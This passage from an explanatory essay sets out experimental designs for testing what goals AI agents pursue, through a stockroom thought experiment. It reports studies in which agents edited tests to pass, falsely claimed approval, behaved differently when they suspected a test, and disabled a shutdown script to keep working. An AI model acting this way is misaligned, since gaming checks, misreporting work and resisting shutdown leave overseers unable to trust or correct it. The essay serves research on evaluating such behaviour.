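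A further check gives the agent a way to cheat. The experimenter removes 20 boxes, closes the supplier and lets the agent edit the display. An agent that controls the displayed number can type in 100, much as the coding agents edited their tests. An agent that controls the actual number of boxes should report the shortage or wait for the supplier to reopen.

Real agents may fall between these types. Let *x* be the number of missing boxes and *e* the number by which the display reads too high. The display then shows a shortage of *x* − *e*, and the agent's order is

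*y* = *x* − *ke*

where *k* is 1 for an agent that relies only on the display and 0 for one that relies only on the true count. If 20 boxes are missing and the display reads 10 too high, these agents order 10 and 20 boxes. An order of 15 means that *k* is 0.5. Language models often act differently when they repeat the same task, so the experimenter should run many copies, vary *x* and *e* independently and estimate *k* from all the orders. The individual orders matter too, because an average of 0.5 could come from half of the copies trusting the display and half checking it.

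For step 8, the experimenter switches off the display. An agent that depends on it should stop correcting shortages, while one that has staff count the boxes should continue. Falsifying the staff count as well would fool both agents. So "controls the boxes" means that the agent controls an estimate of how many there are, and the experiment can show only which sources it uses for that estimate.

Each copy should start fresh, because agents carry habits from one task to the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on a new problem without seeing any record of earlier submissions. Of those that had previously seen a teammate's successful cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

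### Goals that come from the prompt

If the agent passes every step, the experimenter has found what the model controls with that prompt and those tools, but still doesn't know whether the goal belongs to the model. The target of 100 boxes came from the instructions, just as a thermostat's target of 20 degrees might come from the person who set it.

To test whether a goal comes from the prompt or from training, the experimenter can change the prompt and repeat the same disturbances. If the new prompt lowers the target to 60 boxes, an agent that takes its goal from the prompt should replace missing boxes only when fewer than 60 remain. That goal may be a means to a higher goal of doing what the prompt says. If the agent protects something under every prompt, protecting it is more likely to be a goal that the model acquired in training.

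*ImpossibleBench* contains a small experiment of this kind. Its loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and "pass all tests", while the next loosest left out the part about passing. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time with either prompt, so the request to pass the tests wasn't what made them cheat. Their training may have been the cause, but the agents also received a report of failed tests after each attempt and could have inferred the goal from it.

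Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through a run. They used the system prompt to instruct the agent to maximize profits, then after 15 steps edited the prompt to instruct it to keep emissions low. OpenAI's and Google's models switched reliably. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

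Qwen could still read the record of its 15 profitable steps and may have been continuing the pattern, so the result doesn't establish that it has its own goal of making money. One check would be to run the experiment in the other direction, from low emissions to profit. If Qwen then kept cutting emissions, the record would explain the original result better than a goal of making money would. Another check would be to delete the record when the prompt changes.

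A model can also drift when it inherits another agent's record. Nearly all of the models Menon and colleagues tested hardly drifted under 30 steps of pressure. But when some of them took over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already drifted, they continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

Testers can change the prompt but can't remove its influence, because a model always receives some text. An empty prompt doesn't reveal the model's real goals, and a goal that persists across fifty prompts may disappear under the next one.

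### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that suspects a test may correct the stockroom's display because it thinks someone is watching. The measurement is then accurate for agents under test but may not hold when they are at work. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, note that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitoring among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

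Disturbances that already happen in real work are the least suspicious. Boxes go missing from stockrooms and displays fall out of date, so the experimenter can copy the size and timing of such errors from a company's records. By this standard, one wrong answer in a test suite looks like an ordinary mistake, while two contradictory tests look contrived. GPT-5 cheated less on the contradictory tests, perhaps because it recognized them as a trap, or perhaps because one wrong answer was easier to produce than two incompatible ones.

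The experimenter can also run the same disturbance with and without hints that it is a test, such as a company called "Example Corp" or a suspiciously tidy set of files. If the agent's corrections differ, the hints matter. If they don't, the agent may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have recognized both versions as tests. Its written reasoning can reveal suspicion, but an agent that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized one.

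Records of ordinary use avoid most of this problem, because behavior during real work can't be just a reaction to a laboratory. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2 percent. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. But nobody controlled the disturbances, so the records can't distinguish between rival goals the way a false display can.

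Bad behavior in an obvious test is more informative than good behavior. An agent with something to hide has a reason to behave well when it suspects a test, but seldom has a reason to behave worse than usual.

### Disturbances made of words

No theory predicts the effect of adding a sentence to a prompt the way mechanics predicts how far a statue should tilt when pushed. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The harshest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent overall, but the warnings increased it in four models. The agents that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the computers that ran the test. They may have been looking for another route to the answer, or the warning may have discouraged searching more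 than probing.

Adding a sentence to the prompt can also give the agent a new goal. When *ImpossibleBench* switched from its loosest prompt to its strictest, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting puzzles dropped from 92 percent to 1 percent. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. That is closer to changing a thermostat's target temperature than to disturbing the room's temperature by opening a window. The option to flag a task for a human has the same problem, because it came with an instruction to use it.

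Researchers made such a change in 2025 in a dispute over why some language models resisted shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of OpenAI's models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. They might have been protecting themselves or trying to finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind added an instruction that the shutdown took priority over the unfinished problems, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some models still resisted in some versions of the experiment despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

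The added instruction favors the second reading for the models that complied, but it doesn't settle the question, because a model with a goal of staying on and a stronger goal of obeying clear orders would also have complied. A better test would keep the instructions the same and change the situation. If the shutdown comes after the last problem, a model whose only goal is to finish the job has no reason to prevent it, while a model that protects itself has the same reason as before. The experimenter could also let a second computer finish the problems.

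Vaid controlled for wording in another way. In some experiments, agents saw a teammate's cheat, and only its label changed. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, and most copied one labeled as rejected. An agent that controlled whether its own work got accepted should have avoided a method that had just failed. Much of the copying was therefore probably imitation. An experimenter who used only accepted cheats could have mistaken it for the pursuit of a goal.

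*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) keeps the instructions identical and changes the feedback. A model tries to raise or lower a score that depends on a model's internal activity. In some sessions it sees the real scores and in others random ones. The instructions by themselves have the same effect in both kinds of session, so subtracting one result from the other cancels that effect. The study also compares instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it, because real and random scores differ in other ways that might influence the model. In the stockroom, the equivalent would be to show some agents the real display and others a recording from another run.

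All of these methods leave some words in the experiment, because a language model usually receives even a stock level as text. Adding "LOW STOCK" to a display that reads "80" is close to an instruction to order more. To check whether the wording or format affects the orders, the experimenter can repeat the run with plain numbers and several different layouts. If the orders follow the number in every layout, the agent is probably responding to the stock level. If they change with the layout instead, the experimenter has been giving unintended instructions.
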